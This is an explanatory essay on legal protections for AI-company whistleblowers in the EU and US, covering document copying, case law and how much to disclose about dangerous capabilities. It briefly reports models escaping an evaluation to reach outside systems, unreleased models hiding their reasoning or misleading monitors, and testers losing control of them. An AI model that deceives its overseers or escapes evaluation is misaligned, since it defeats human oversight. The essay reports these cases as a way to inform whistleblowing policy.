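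The Whistleblower Directive does not affect national or EU rules on classified information or legal professional privilege, so it gives no immunity to someone who breaks them. The exception for classified information could apply to tests of AI models for nuclear or biological weapons risks if a government supplied classified questions or classified the results. A company cannot create this exception by marking its own report "secret", because governments decide what is classified.

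### The dates and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 87 has applied since August 2, 2026. Before then, the Commission warned that employees had no legal protection against retaliation if they breached nondisclosure agreements to report AI Act violations, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Some reports about AI already qualified for protection because they concerned product safety, privacy or another area listed in the directive. AIWI argued that the whole AI Act was a product safety law and therefore already covered. That argument now matters mainly to people who reported before August 2, 2026.

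The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, days before Article 87 began to apply. It does not appear to have changed Article 87 or its date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) presents the postponement of duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, as the Omnibus's most important change. Those duties now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, companies cannot infringe them, so employees have fewer violations to report.

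The Omnibus matters less to staff of frontier developers, because the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, those duties include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the act treats as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model is inadequately protected against hackers.

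National law can still cause problems. Article 87 applies directly, but it refers to a directive that takes effect through 27 sets of national rules, and Koivula and Koch expect some countries to be late in adding the AI Act to theirs. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several countries needed to improve the scope of their laws and their protection against retaliation. France should present fewer problems because its whistleblower law covers any violation of EU law.

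### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission launched a whistleblower tool in November 2025, more than eight months before Article 87 applied. The tool belongs to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, people with a professional connection to the companies the office supervises can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

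Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) says the EU AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three staff members receive all reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which had some input into the channel's policies, approves of these arrangements but says it can't verify them in practice. The AI Act separately requires the Commission to protect trade secrets that it obtains in its work.

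An employee who reports anonymously may still be identifiable from the documents she sends. If only six people received an evaluation report, sending it to the AI Office narrows the possible sources to six. She can still qualify for protection under the Whistleblower Directive if her employer later identifies her. To remain anonymous, she also has to choose the right form, because the AI Office runs two complaint channels that require a name.

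It is less clear whether reporting through the tool is as safe as reporting to a national authority. Koivula and Koch, writing before Article 87 applied, thought national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection. But Article 6(4) gives the same protection to someone who reports to an EU body, so an employee in the EU shouldn't lose her rights by using the tool.

### The same test result in Paris and San Francisco

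Claire works in Paris and Maria in San Francisco for the same American developer. Both have ordinary access to a secret report showing that the developer's newest model, already on sale in Europe and the United States, gives detailed help with attacks on hospital networks. Managers read the report, did nothing, and told customers that the model's safeguards prevent such help. Claire reasonably believes that the company has breached its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risks. Maria suspects that the statement to customers violates California consumer protection law.

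| | Claire in Paris | Maria in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret claim after a confidential report to an authority at home | Fails if she reasonably thought the disclosure necessary | Fails if she reported solely a suspected violation |
| Contract claim over the same report | Fails on the same condition | Unsettled |
| Dismissal | Illegal unless the employer proves other good grounds | Illegal under state law if she has reasonable cause, but she may lose that protection if the report reveals a trade secret |
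| Report to the AI Office | Same protection as a report to a French authority | Almost certainly no federal immunity |
| Disclosure to a newspaper | Protection in the situations listed in Article 15 | No federal immunity |
| Full report to her own lawyer for advice | Not expressly covered | Expressly immune if made solely to report or investigate the suspected violation |

Claire is in a much better position overall, mainly because one law deals with the trade secret, the contract and her job. Maria has to rely on both a federal immunity and state employment law, which have different conditions.

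The American immunity is better for an employee in a few respects. Maria needs only a suspicion to be immune, while Claire needs reasonable grounds. Maria also doesn't have to show that each page was necessary, and she can show her lawyer the complete report. Claire could probably consult a lawyer safely too, but the Whistleblower Directive doesn't list private lawyers among its reporting channels.

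Like the British act, the European rules might not help Claire if the American parent company sued her in the United States for sending the report to the AI Office.

### Dangers that infringe no EU rule

If the company had complied with every EU rule, Claire would be in a weaker position. The Whistleblower Directive also covers lawful conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules, which Koivula and Koch take to include attempts to get around the letter of the law. A developer that split its training between subsidiaries to avoid the stricter duties for advanced models might qualify. Claire could argue more broadly that any dangerous release defeats the AI Act's purpose of protecting health and safety. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would turn a rule about evasion into one about danger in general.

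The gap in protection is narrower for advanced models already on the market, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is broad and a company that ignores a serious danger has often breached it. However, the text of the AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether an employee can get protection for reporting a risk that arises only from a company's internal use of a model. This matters because a model can do damage outside the company before anyone sells it, as shown by the models that broke out of an OpenAI evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

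Article 5(b) of the Trade Secrets Directive may protect employees who disclose conduct that is legal, because "misconduct" and "wrongdoing" seem to mean more than illegality. Hiding a failed safety test from the public could be wrongdoing even if no law required the company to publish it, but an honest disagreement about whether a model is safe probably isn't. According to the European Parliament's official summary, the exception covers only wrongdoing that is "directly relevant". Even if the exception applied, it wouldn't protect Claire from losing her job.

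National law and human rights law go further. French law also protects reports of a threat to the public interest, so Claire may have a good claim even without a violation. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee of the accounting firm PwC who had given a journalist confidential documents about clients' tax arrangements. The court accepted that information about lawful conduct can be important enough to justify disclosing it. The court weighs the public interest against the harm to the employer, so an employee can't be confident of the result in advance.

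The AI Office will consider some reports that the Whistleblower Directive may not cover, so an employee may lack legal protection even if the office's reporting tool accepts her report. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the tool covers "harmful practices" as well as suspected infringements.

### Employees outside the EU

Maria may know about the same AI Act infringement as Claire, because the act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Like Claire, she can use the AI Office's tool. But AIWI says that an employee in California won't get EU protection against retaliation, so she would rely mostly on anonymity. She might have some protection under American securities law if her information showed that the company had misled its shareholders, though AIWI notes that this requires a separate procedure.

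Maria could report the AI Act infringement to California's attorney general instead. The federal immunity would probably cover trade secrets in her report even though the AI Act is European law. But California's general whistleblower law protects reports of violations of state, federal or local law. If Maria reported only a European violation, the company might be unable to sue her for misappropriation but still be free to fire her.

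Koivula and Koch think that protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship, not on citizenship. On their reading, an American employed in Paris under a California contract qualifies when she reports a breach of EU law, as does someone working in San Francisco under a contract governed by EU law. The Whistleblower Directive doesn't say this explicitly, and the employee in San Francisco would still need a court willing to enforce the protection. Most people who test American models have neither a European workplace nor a European contract.

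## Copying documents as evidence

An employee who has the right to report a danger can still be fired or lose a lawsuit for copying the documents that prove it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive excuses both the report and most ways of acquiring the information. American law mostly treats reporting information and taking documents separately.

The distinction between describing a problem and copying documents has a practical basis. An employee who describes a failed test reveals only what she chooses to say. A copied folder may also contain customers' private data and secrets unrelated to the danger, and a thief could take it from her home years later.

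### Disclosing and acquiring

Under trade secret law, acquiring a secret by improper means is misappropriation even if the person never shows it to anyone. The federal statute on trade secret theft, 18 U.S.C. § 1832, lists copying, photographing and downloading a secret as separate ways to commit the crime, though it also requires an intent to economically benefit someone other than the owner.

The federal immunity covers liability only for "the disclosure of a trade secret", and paragraph (5) of section 1833(b) generally excludes acts that other laws prohibit, such as unlawful access. Taylor and Stein interpret this to mean that a whistleblower can still be liable for how she acquired a secret. The judge in *Pircio* rejected that distinction between acquiring and disclosing a secret, at least for trade secret claims.

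The *Pircio* reading seems to be the better one when an employee had ordinary access to the file, since the example in paragraph (5) concerns people who get in without permission. But claims under other laws can still succeed. In *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, the employee had taken a laptop and forwarded confidential files to her personal email. The judge let the company's computer fraud claim proceed, noting that the employee hadn't shown that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a "trade secret law", the only kind of law the immunity covers.

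### Authorized access after *Van Buren*

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. Courts used to disagree about whether it covers employees who may open a file but use it in ways that company policy forbids. David Nosal left an executive search firm to compete with it, and former colleagues sent him the firm's confidential data. A Ninth Circuit panel held that employees exceed their access when they break their employer's restrictions on use, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. A larger panel of the same court rejected that reading in *U.S. v. Nosal* (2012).

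The Supreme Court settled most of the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a license plate in a database that he was entitled to search for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because a person does that by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to him, not by misusing information he is entitled to look up. If such misuse counted, an employee could commit a federal crime by reading the news on a work computer.

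An AI tester who downloads an evaluation report that her account lets her open therefore probably doesn't violate the act, even if company policy forbids personal copies. She probably does violate it if she uses a colleague's password, gets around a permission setting, or logs in after the company has fired her. The Court did not decide whether a written rule alone can put a folder off limits or whether a technical barrier is necessary. If a company forgets to lock a folder that its policy reserves for the security team, an engineer outside the team can't be sure that she may open it.

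*Van Buren* doesn't affect contract claims or state computer crime laws. It also doesn't help an employee who deletes files to hide what she copied.

### When a company may fire someone for copying

The Sixth Circuit set out the most detailed test in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008). Kathleen Niswander, an insurance claims adjuster who worked from home, had joined a class action accusing her employer of discriminating against women. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She had nothing about pay, so she sent material about her supervisor's alleged retaliation against her, including claim files whose only use was to help her remember it. Some of the documents contained policyholders' personal information. The company fired her when it learned she had sent them.

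The court asked whether she had acted reasonably in giving her lawyers the documents. It listed six factors:

1. How the employee obtained the documents.
2. Whom she gave them to.
3. What they contain, including how much they need to stay confidential and how relevant they are to her claim.
4. Why she handed them over, and in particular whether the other side had formally requested them.
5. The scope of the employer's privacy policy.
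6. Whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander lost. Only the first two factors arguably favored her, because she had the files for her work and gave them only to lawyers. These factors carried little weight, since she had gone looking for evidence and could have written notes instead. However, a lower court had rejected the company's conversion claim, so the company could fire her for sending the documents but could not collect damages for it.

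Judges McKeague and Gilman disagreed about the sixth factor. McKeague thought that an employee who can preserve evidence without breaking the rules must do so. Gilman thought that copying might still be reasonable, for example if an employee reasonably believes she is facing discrimination and takes documents to a lawyer for advice. McKeague's view would almost never allow AI employees to copy documents, because they can nearly always take notes instead.

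The court also discussed two earlier cases that show how much the first two factors can matter. An employee named O'Day searched his supervisor's office on the night he missed a promotion, then showed a colleague what he had copied, and he lost his case. Another employee, Kempcke, came across apparent evidence of age discrimination on a computer his company had issued to him. He gave the evidence to his lawyer and refused to return it, and an appeals court let his retaliation claim proceed.

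Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, copied more than 1,800 pages to prove sex discrimination. She had access to the pages through her job, but she had signed a confidentiality agreement, and many of the pages contained salaries and social security numbers, according to Littler (2010). Her lawyers produced the pages in her lawsuit, and the company took no action at first. She then copied the performance appraisal of the man promoted over her, and the company fired her after her lawyers used it to question him under oath.

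In *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010), the Supreme Court of New Jersey reinstated a jury verdict in Quinlan's favor. The court held that the law did not protect her copying in these circumstances but did protect her lawyers' use of the appraisal, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers With Little Protection* (2010) criticizes the "murky" test for giving companies little guidance about when they may discipline someone. The criticism is fair, and employees have the same difficulty. Quinlan might well have lost if the company had fired her as soon as it learned of the 1,800 pages she had copied.

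Both cases arose under discrimination laws. A court hearing a retaliation claim under SB 53 could borrow their tests but wouldn't have to.

### When an employee is liable for copying

Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at a General Dynamics company that she suspected of hiding inventions the Army had a right to use. After learning that she would lose her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. She looked only at file names and testified that when one seemed relevant, "I just grabbed the whole folder". The folders contained other contractors' trade secrets, privileged legal communications and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

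In *Mary Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment against Cafasso for breaching her confidentiality agreement, along with an award of legal fees to the company. The court did not decide whether whistleblowers should have a public policy exception to such agreements. Even with one, an employee would have to show that removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue her claim, which Cafasso had not done. Her contact with government investigators did not excuse how much she took.

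Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, a San Diego bank, did much better, although he took surprising risks. He reported suspected violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the bank's main regulator, and gave them confidential information to support his reports. He also sent bank files to his personal email, put others on a USB drive and opened some on his girlfriend's computer. He emailed his mother a spreadsheet of customers' Social Security numbers for safekeeping, because he feared the bank would destroy its records. The bank fired him. He sued, and the bank countersued within days. According to Courthouse News, it later argued that he had wanted to do as much damage as possible and help investors betting against its shares.

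In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the Southern District of California let seven of Erhart's whistleblower defenses go forward, treating them as arguments that enforcing the confidentiality agreement would violate public policy. According to Orrick's *Whistleblower’s Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017), she found that whistleblower laws would protect his alleged communications with the government. She considered his copying of documents separately. As Littler's *Trade Secrets and Whistleblower Disclosures* explains, she accepted that whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations, and applied the *Cafasso* test to particular documents. Erhart said he had chosen each one because it related to a specific allegation.

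The law firm White and Williams objected that the decision effectively approved taking consumers' personal information. This is a reasonable worry about the spreadsheet, but the judge had decided only that the employee's defenses could continue.

A jury rejected all six of the bank's claims that reached it, including breach of contract and violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It awarded Erhart $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation, according to the Southern District of California's *Charles Matthew Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld the award in February 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October. The result is encouraging for whistleblowers, but a jury verdict isn't a precedent, and Erhart spent ten years in court.

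An employee of an AI developer could adapt Erhart's defense even if the danger she reported involved no violation of law. One of the statutes he relied on protects bank employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee covered by SB 53 could argue that it similarly shows a public policy in favor of reporting catastrophic risks, so her company can't enforce a confidentiality agreement against copying that was reasonably necessary for her report. But SB 53 doesn't mention copying, and an employee not protected by any statute would have a much weaker argument.

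### What companies see in their logs

A company's logs can show who opened a file, when, and where a copy went, but not why. An engineer who uploads an evaluation report to her personal account to warn a regulator may leave the same record as one taking it to a rival. The recent suits against Xuechen Li, formerly of xAI, and Di Liu, formerly of Apple, began with allegations of this kind of copying, but neither man was accused of taking files to expose a danger.

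A developer also can't safely wait to learn why an employee copied documents, because it may never recover a secret that has reached a competitor. Taylor and Stein advise companies to go to court quickly, and xAI obtained its order against Li within five days. Even a sincere whistleblower may store files carelessly, and a dishonest employee can claim to be a whistleblower after the company catches her. The Sixth Circuit worried that too much protection would encourage employees to steal documents to use in a future dispute.

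This argument is strongest against wholesale copying. Logs record how much a person copied but not why, and someone who copied one relevant report is much easier to believe than someone who copied an entire drive the week before she resigned.

### Why notes may not be enough

Without documents, an employee may have only her word against the company's. BofI's chief executive told investors and analysts that Erhart was a poor performer whose emails were often incoherent. Jurors could read the emails, and they found that the bank had defamed him by calling him incompetent. An AI tester who had only her memory of a test score would find it harder to rebut a company's claim that she was confused.

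Courts prefer that employees take notes rather than copy documents, and let their lawyers request the documents during a lawsuit. This works reasonably well in a discrimination case. But a tester who reports a danger that breaks no law may have no lawsuit through which to request the documents, and the official she tells may have no power to demand them. By the time anyone asks for them, the company may have deleted them under an ordinary retention policy.

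Good notes can still help an investigator. If the tester records a report's title, date, author and location, an investigator with legal powers can ask for that exact document, and the company will have trouble denying that it exists. Her lawyer can also demand in writing that the company preserve the evidence, though the letter may reveal who she is. The notes may themselves contain secrets, so she should treat them as carefully as she would a copy.

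### Four files an AI employee might copy

In this example, a tester believes that her company has lied to a regulator about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. She has ordinary access to all the material described below and intends to give her copies only to her lawyer.

An evaluation report showing the failed test is the easiest of the four to justify. It bears directly on the lie, it is a single document, and its tables may be too detailed to reproduce from memory. Her position would be stronger if she left out any appendix that prints the model's attack code, since the scores prove the lie without it. The company could still accuse her of breaking its policy on personal copies, and under McKeague's view she should have taken notes instead.

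An internal message thread may be the only proof that managers knew about the result before they spoke to the regulator. It probably has little value to a competitor, and if the company automatically deletes messages after 30 days, she has a good reason to preserve it. But threads also cover other subjects and may include privileged advice from the company's lawyers. She should copy the relevant exchange, with enough context to be fair, rather than the whole channel.

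Copying a code repository is much harder to justify. The usual method downloads every file and the history of changes, much as Cafasso took whole folders. If the tester wants to show that someone switched off a safeguard, she needs only the record of that change. Its identifying number and date may be enough for an investigator to find it.

Copying model weights is the hardest to justify because the weights alone prove almost nothing. Nobody can identify a dangerous capability by reading the numbers in the file. An official would need expensive hardware and skilled staff to run the model, and would then be repeating tests that the evaluation report already describes. If the official doubted the report, the company could let an expert test the model on the company's computers.

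Taking the weights also does the most harm. A copy on a personal drive would be easier to steal than the original, so an employee who was worried about the model being used for cyberattacks would be increasing that risk. Two of the *Niswander* factors would weigh against her, because the need to keep the weights confidential is very strong and she would have several other ways to preserve the evidence.

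There might be an exception if the weights themselves were the evidence, for example if an employee suspected that the company would secretly replace a dangerous model before an inspection. Even then, she could record a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later compare it with the hash of the model the company produced. The hash wouldn't let anyone run or rebuild the model, so she could preserve evidence of a substitution without taking the weights.

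## Describing unreleased capabilities or weight security without revealing secrets

An employee who copies no documents still has to decide how much to say. Without details such as test scores, transcripts and training methods, she can offer an outsider little except her word that a model is dangerous. But these details are often secret, and some of them would help a criminal.

Outsiders can't check an employee's claim about an unreleased model because they have no access to the model. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that many potentially catastrophic risks could appear long before a release, which makes employees vital for spotting them. It also says executives are right to fear that staff might release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing".

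### The layers of a warning

Suppose a large California developer tests whether an unreleased model can take control of a simulated water utility. The model succeeds in 7 of 10 runs. In its published safety framework, the company set a limit of 2 and promised to suspend staff access to any model that exceeds the limit until new safeguards are in place. A week later, hundreds of employees are still using the model, and managers plan to release it in two weeks.

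A tester who wants to warn someone could reveal several layers of information:

| Layer | Example | Added credibility | Commercial harm | Public hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A danger exists | "An unreleased model is dangerous" | Low: it rests on her word | Very low | Very low |
| Severity | "It can take over a water utility's controls" | Some: people can judge whether the claim matters, but not whether it is true | Low: rivals learn roughly how capable the model is | Low |
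| Measurement | "It succeeded in 7 of 10 runs, and the limit is 2" | High: an investigator can check it | Low to moderate | Low, if she leaves out the test itself |
| How the model was built | Architecture and training method | Usually little | Very high | Moderate to high: others could build a similar model |
| How to reproduce the result | Prompts, tools and transcripts | Very high for anyone who has the model | Moderate: it reveals the company's test methods | Very high |

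Revealing the training method would harm the company most but do little to prove that the model can attack a water utility, so the tester can nearly always leave it out. An exception is a danger that comes from the design itself, such as a model reasoning in a form that people can't monitor. According to the blog thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 were worried about this. Even then, the tester can say, without explaining how the design works, that nobody can read the model's reasoning.

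Instructions for reproducing the result are the strongest evidence for someone who has the model, but the public doesn't have it. If the tester published transcripts of a successful attack, readers couldn't check her claim, and criminals might find that some of the steps work without the model. Researchers use the term *information hazard* for true information that can cause harm when it spreads.

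The hazard also depends on whether the model has been released. A criminal who learns that it can attack water utilities has nothing to try until the company releases the model, after which he knows which product to use.

The measurement usually adds the most credibility for the least harm. It gives an investigator something specific to confirm or refute, and a competitor who has never seen the test learns little from the score. The exact score also matters, because a score of 7 is strong evidence that the model is over the limit, while a score of 3 could easily be luck. If the model's true success rate were 20%, right at the limit, and the runs were independent, it would succeed 7 or more times in fewer than one in a thousand sets of ten runs, but 3 or more times in about a third of them. Ten runs are too few to show how far over the limit the model is, since a score of 7 is plausibly consistent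 with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

### One warning for three recipients

The tester could write this to the company's board:

> Our unreleased model took control of a simulated water utility in 7 of 10 runs on March 3, above our published limit of 2. Our framework requires us to suspend access above that limit, but on March 10 several hundred staff could still use the model, and management plans to release it on March 24. The scores, prompts and transcripts are in evaluation report 14, which the safety team can show you. Please suspend access now, and delay the release until a second team has repeated the test with at least 50 runs.

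The message leaves out the training method, which the board doesn't need, and the attack transcripts, which shouldn't be in directors' email. These omissions take away almost none of its credibility, because the directors can ask for the report. But the directors may side with the managers, who will probably learn who complained.

She could send a similar message to the state attorney general's office, in confidence and through her lawyer:

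> I test AI models for a frontier developer, which my lawyer will name. On March 3, an unreleased model took control of a simulated water utility in 7 of 10 runs. In its published framework, the company sets a limit of 2 and promises to suspend staff access if a model exceeds it. Staff still had access on March 10, and the company plans to release the model on March 24. I suspect this violates SB 53. Evaluation report 14, dated March 4, contains the results. I have left out the prompts and the attack steps, but I can tell you who holds them.

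Without the prompts, an official can't repeat the test or judge whether the simulation resembled a real utility, so he has to trust her or demand the report. The federal immunity lets her safely tell him more if he needs it. If the limit were only an internal rule, she might not be immune and should leave out anything that could be a trade secret.

A public statement would have to say much less:

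> My company has an unreleased AI model that went far over the company's own limit for dangerous capabilities. The company promised to restrict such a model and has not done so. I have told the authorities, and I will not describe the test.

This statement does very little to help competitors or criminals, but without the numbers it also loses most of its credibility. Readers can't tell whether the score was 7 or 4, and the company can reply that she has misread its framework. Adding "7 of 10, against a limit of 2" would make that reply less convincing and do little extra harm to anyone. Her legal position is poor with or without the numbers, because her confidentiality agreement almost certainly covers both versions and the federal immunity doesn't extend to public statements.

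### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

A warning can get an employee into trouble even if it never leaves the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*, worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he gave his account of his dismissal to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

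In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly said it was helpful. A few weeks later, he says, OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board then pressed management about security. Human resources gave Aschenbrenner an official warning for sending the memo to the board. He says the person who gave the warning told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

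The alleged leak involved another document, in which Aschenbrenner had written ideas about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. He sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he says was normal at OpenAI. He first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document linked to internal slides, but the researchers couldn't open them.

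Aschenbrenner says that when he asked OpenAI what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He replied that the company had already published a four-year planning horizon when it announced the superalignment team.

Before the dismissal, a company lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AGI, whether the government should be involved, and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI searched his digital records and found the document. He says the company also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he couldn't at first remember whom he had sent the document to, and of discussing policy with outsiders in a way it disliked. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than warning him because it had already warned him over the security memo. He turned down equity worth nearly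 $1 million rather than sign a nondisclosure agreement.

Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, first reported that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but they could not establish what that information was. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on Aschenbrenner's interview, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

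A month later, OpenAI disputed his account. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated his concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article syndicated in The Star. The article revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. CryptoSlate reports that Bourgeois also rejected Aschenbrenner's description of the company's security, "notably this incident, which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined".

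OpenAI's answer may concern a different incident. Aschenbrenner said the one he meant took place a few weeks after he wrote the memo, when he already worked at OpenAI, while OpenAI says the breach in the article happened before he joined. A footnote to Patel's transcript also says an item it once linked to was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant.

OpenAI and Aschenbrenner agree that the company accused him of leaking, but they disagree about whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. Most of the details come from Aschenbrenner, who has an interest in how people see the case, and OpenAI has not published the records that could settle the disagreement.

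The line OpenAI objected to doesn't look like a trade secret, since a competitor could have learned the planning horizon from OpenAI's own announcement. OpenAI has a better argument that the document was confidential. An internal plan can show that a company really believes its public forecasts, and a remark about what the company has not prepared for is new information even if the dates are already public. A broad confidentiality agreement could cover both. Aschenbrenner had removed the information about the cluster, which he considered sensitive, but OpenAI objected to a different part of the document.

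### Why a security flaw is different

Criminals could learn from a warning about a dangerous capability that a model might be useful to them, but they would still need access to it. A warning about weak protection of the weights could help them get that access. If an employee tells a newspaper that the weights are on an unlocked backup server, a thief may copy them before the company secures the server. The company couldn't recover the stolen weights, even if it cancelled the model's release.

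An employee can describe poor weight security at different levels of detail. She could say that her company can't protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service, that 300 people can copy them without a second person's approval, or that a particular server has no access controls. The first statement helps an attacker very little, since a capable intelligence service has probably probed the company already. A spy could learn from the second that recruiting any one of those 300 people would be enough. The third is close to instructions for an attack. She should give the server's name only to someone who can secure it, and can publish more once the company has fixed the problem.

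Aschenbrenner's public criticism was similar to the first statement. He said that OpenAI's protection was inadequate but described no particular weakness. Outsiders therefore had difficulty evaluating his criticism, and OpenAI could easily deny it.

The risk that disclosure will invite a theft can't justify hiding a security problem from everyone. According to The Star, the hacker who broke into OpenAI in 2023 took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI. Executives told employees in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and seemed to be a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

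OpenAI had a defensible reason not to tell the public where valuable discussions were stored. But it could have told the FBI in confidence without revealing anything to other hackers, and the FBI could better judge whether the hacker had foreign ties. SB 53 probably wouldn't require a developer to report a similar breach today, because the hacker took discussions rather than weights.

### Reporting outcomes without methods

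The simplest way to avoid revealing secrets is to describe what happened and leave out the technical methods. More than two dozen people did roughly this in November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, they warned that some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and that testers at times could not keep the models under control. The published accounts of the warning contain no training methods or instructions for repeating the tests.

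The warning was credible mainly because so many people gave it. One anonymous tester might be mistaken or resentful, but two dozen people at two competing companies are much less likely to share a grudge. They may still have repeated one another's impressions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two dozen independent tests would be.

IBTimes UK quotes the companies' replies to the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

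The loss of detail matters more when someone has to choose a response. Some of the employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. A reader can't tell from the reports who is right, because that depends on how often the models deceived their testers and what happened when the testers tried to correct the behavior. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. A public hearing would make their accounts more credible, but it wouldn't protect the companies' secrets, so Congress would probably have to hear the most useful evidence in a closed session.

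### Staged and coordinated disclosure

Security researchers have long had a similar problem. Someone who finds a flaw in widely used software needs to warn people, but criminals read the warning too. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher tells the software's developer first, gives it time (often 90 days) to fix the flaw, and then publishes.

In 2024, policy researchers proposed adapting this practice to dangerous AI capabilities. Developers, outside testers and others who discover such a capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass serious reports to agencies and companies that could prepare defenses before the public learned of the capability. In the water utility example, officials could study the model's seven successful attacks to find the weaknesses it exploited and help real utilities fix them. They would need the transcripts,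 which are the most useful information for defenders but also the most dangerous to publish.

The proposal has some practical problems. Nobody has defined a dangerous capability very precisely, so cautious companies might overwhelm the coordinator with trivial reports while others report too little. No agency is clearly responsible for newer risks, such as models that deceive their operators. The proposal also built on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

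An employee can follow the same sequence by telling the board first, then an agency, and finally the public, giving each wider audience less detail. An outside security researcher usually owes the manufacturer no duty of confidence and can threaten to publish if it does nothing. But an employee who publishes may lose her job and face a lawsuit, even if she waited for a deadline to pass. A fixed deadline also works better for a software flaw that engineers can repair in weeks than for a dangerous capability that nobody knows how to remove.

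### Secure intake and verification

Employees can give an agency more detail than they can give the public if the agency can keep it secure. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that federal whistleblower legislation create a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office, ideally at an agency experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. It suggests that the natural choice would be the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which received developers' reports under the Biden order, if those reports continued. It adds that companies would worry less about their trade secrets if the law protected only reports made through this process.

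Restricting protection to one office would leave employees with no alternative if it ignored them. The office would also need staff who understand AI evaluations, because an official who can't tell whether 7 of 10 is alarming could keep the tester's report secret but wouldn't know whether to act on it.

Verification could reduce how much the office needs to know. In the simplest method, which requires no new technology, an official visits the company, watches an expert repeat the water utility test on the company's computers, and leaves with only the score. The employee has to reveal only which model and which test to ask for. Without those details, a company trying to hide the problem might offer a weaker model or an easier test.

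Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a much harder version, in which rival countries check each other's compliance without exposing their models, data or code. They propose six largely independent methods:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signs of activity, such as power use
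- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

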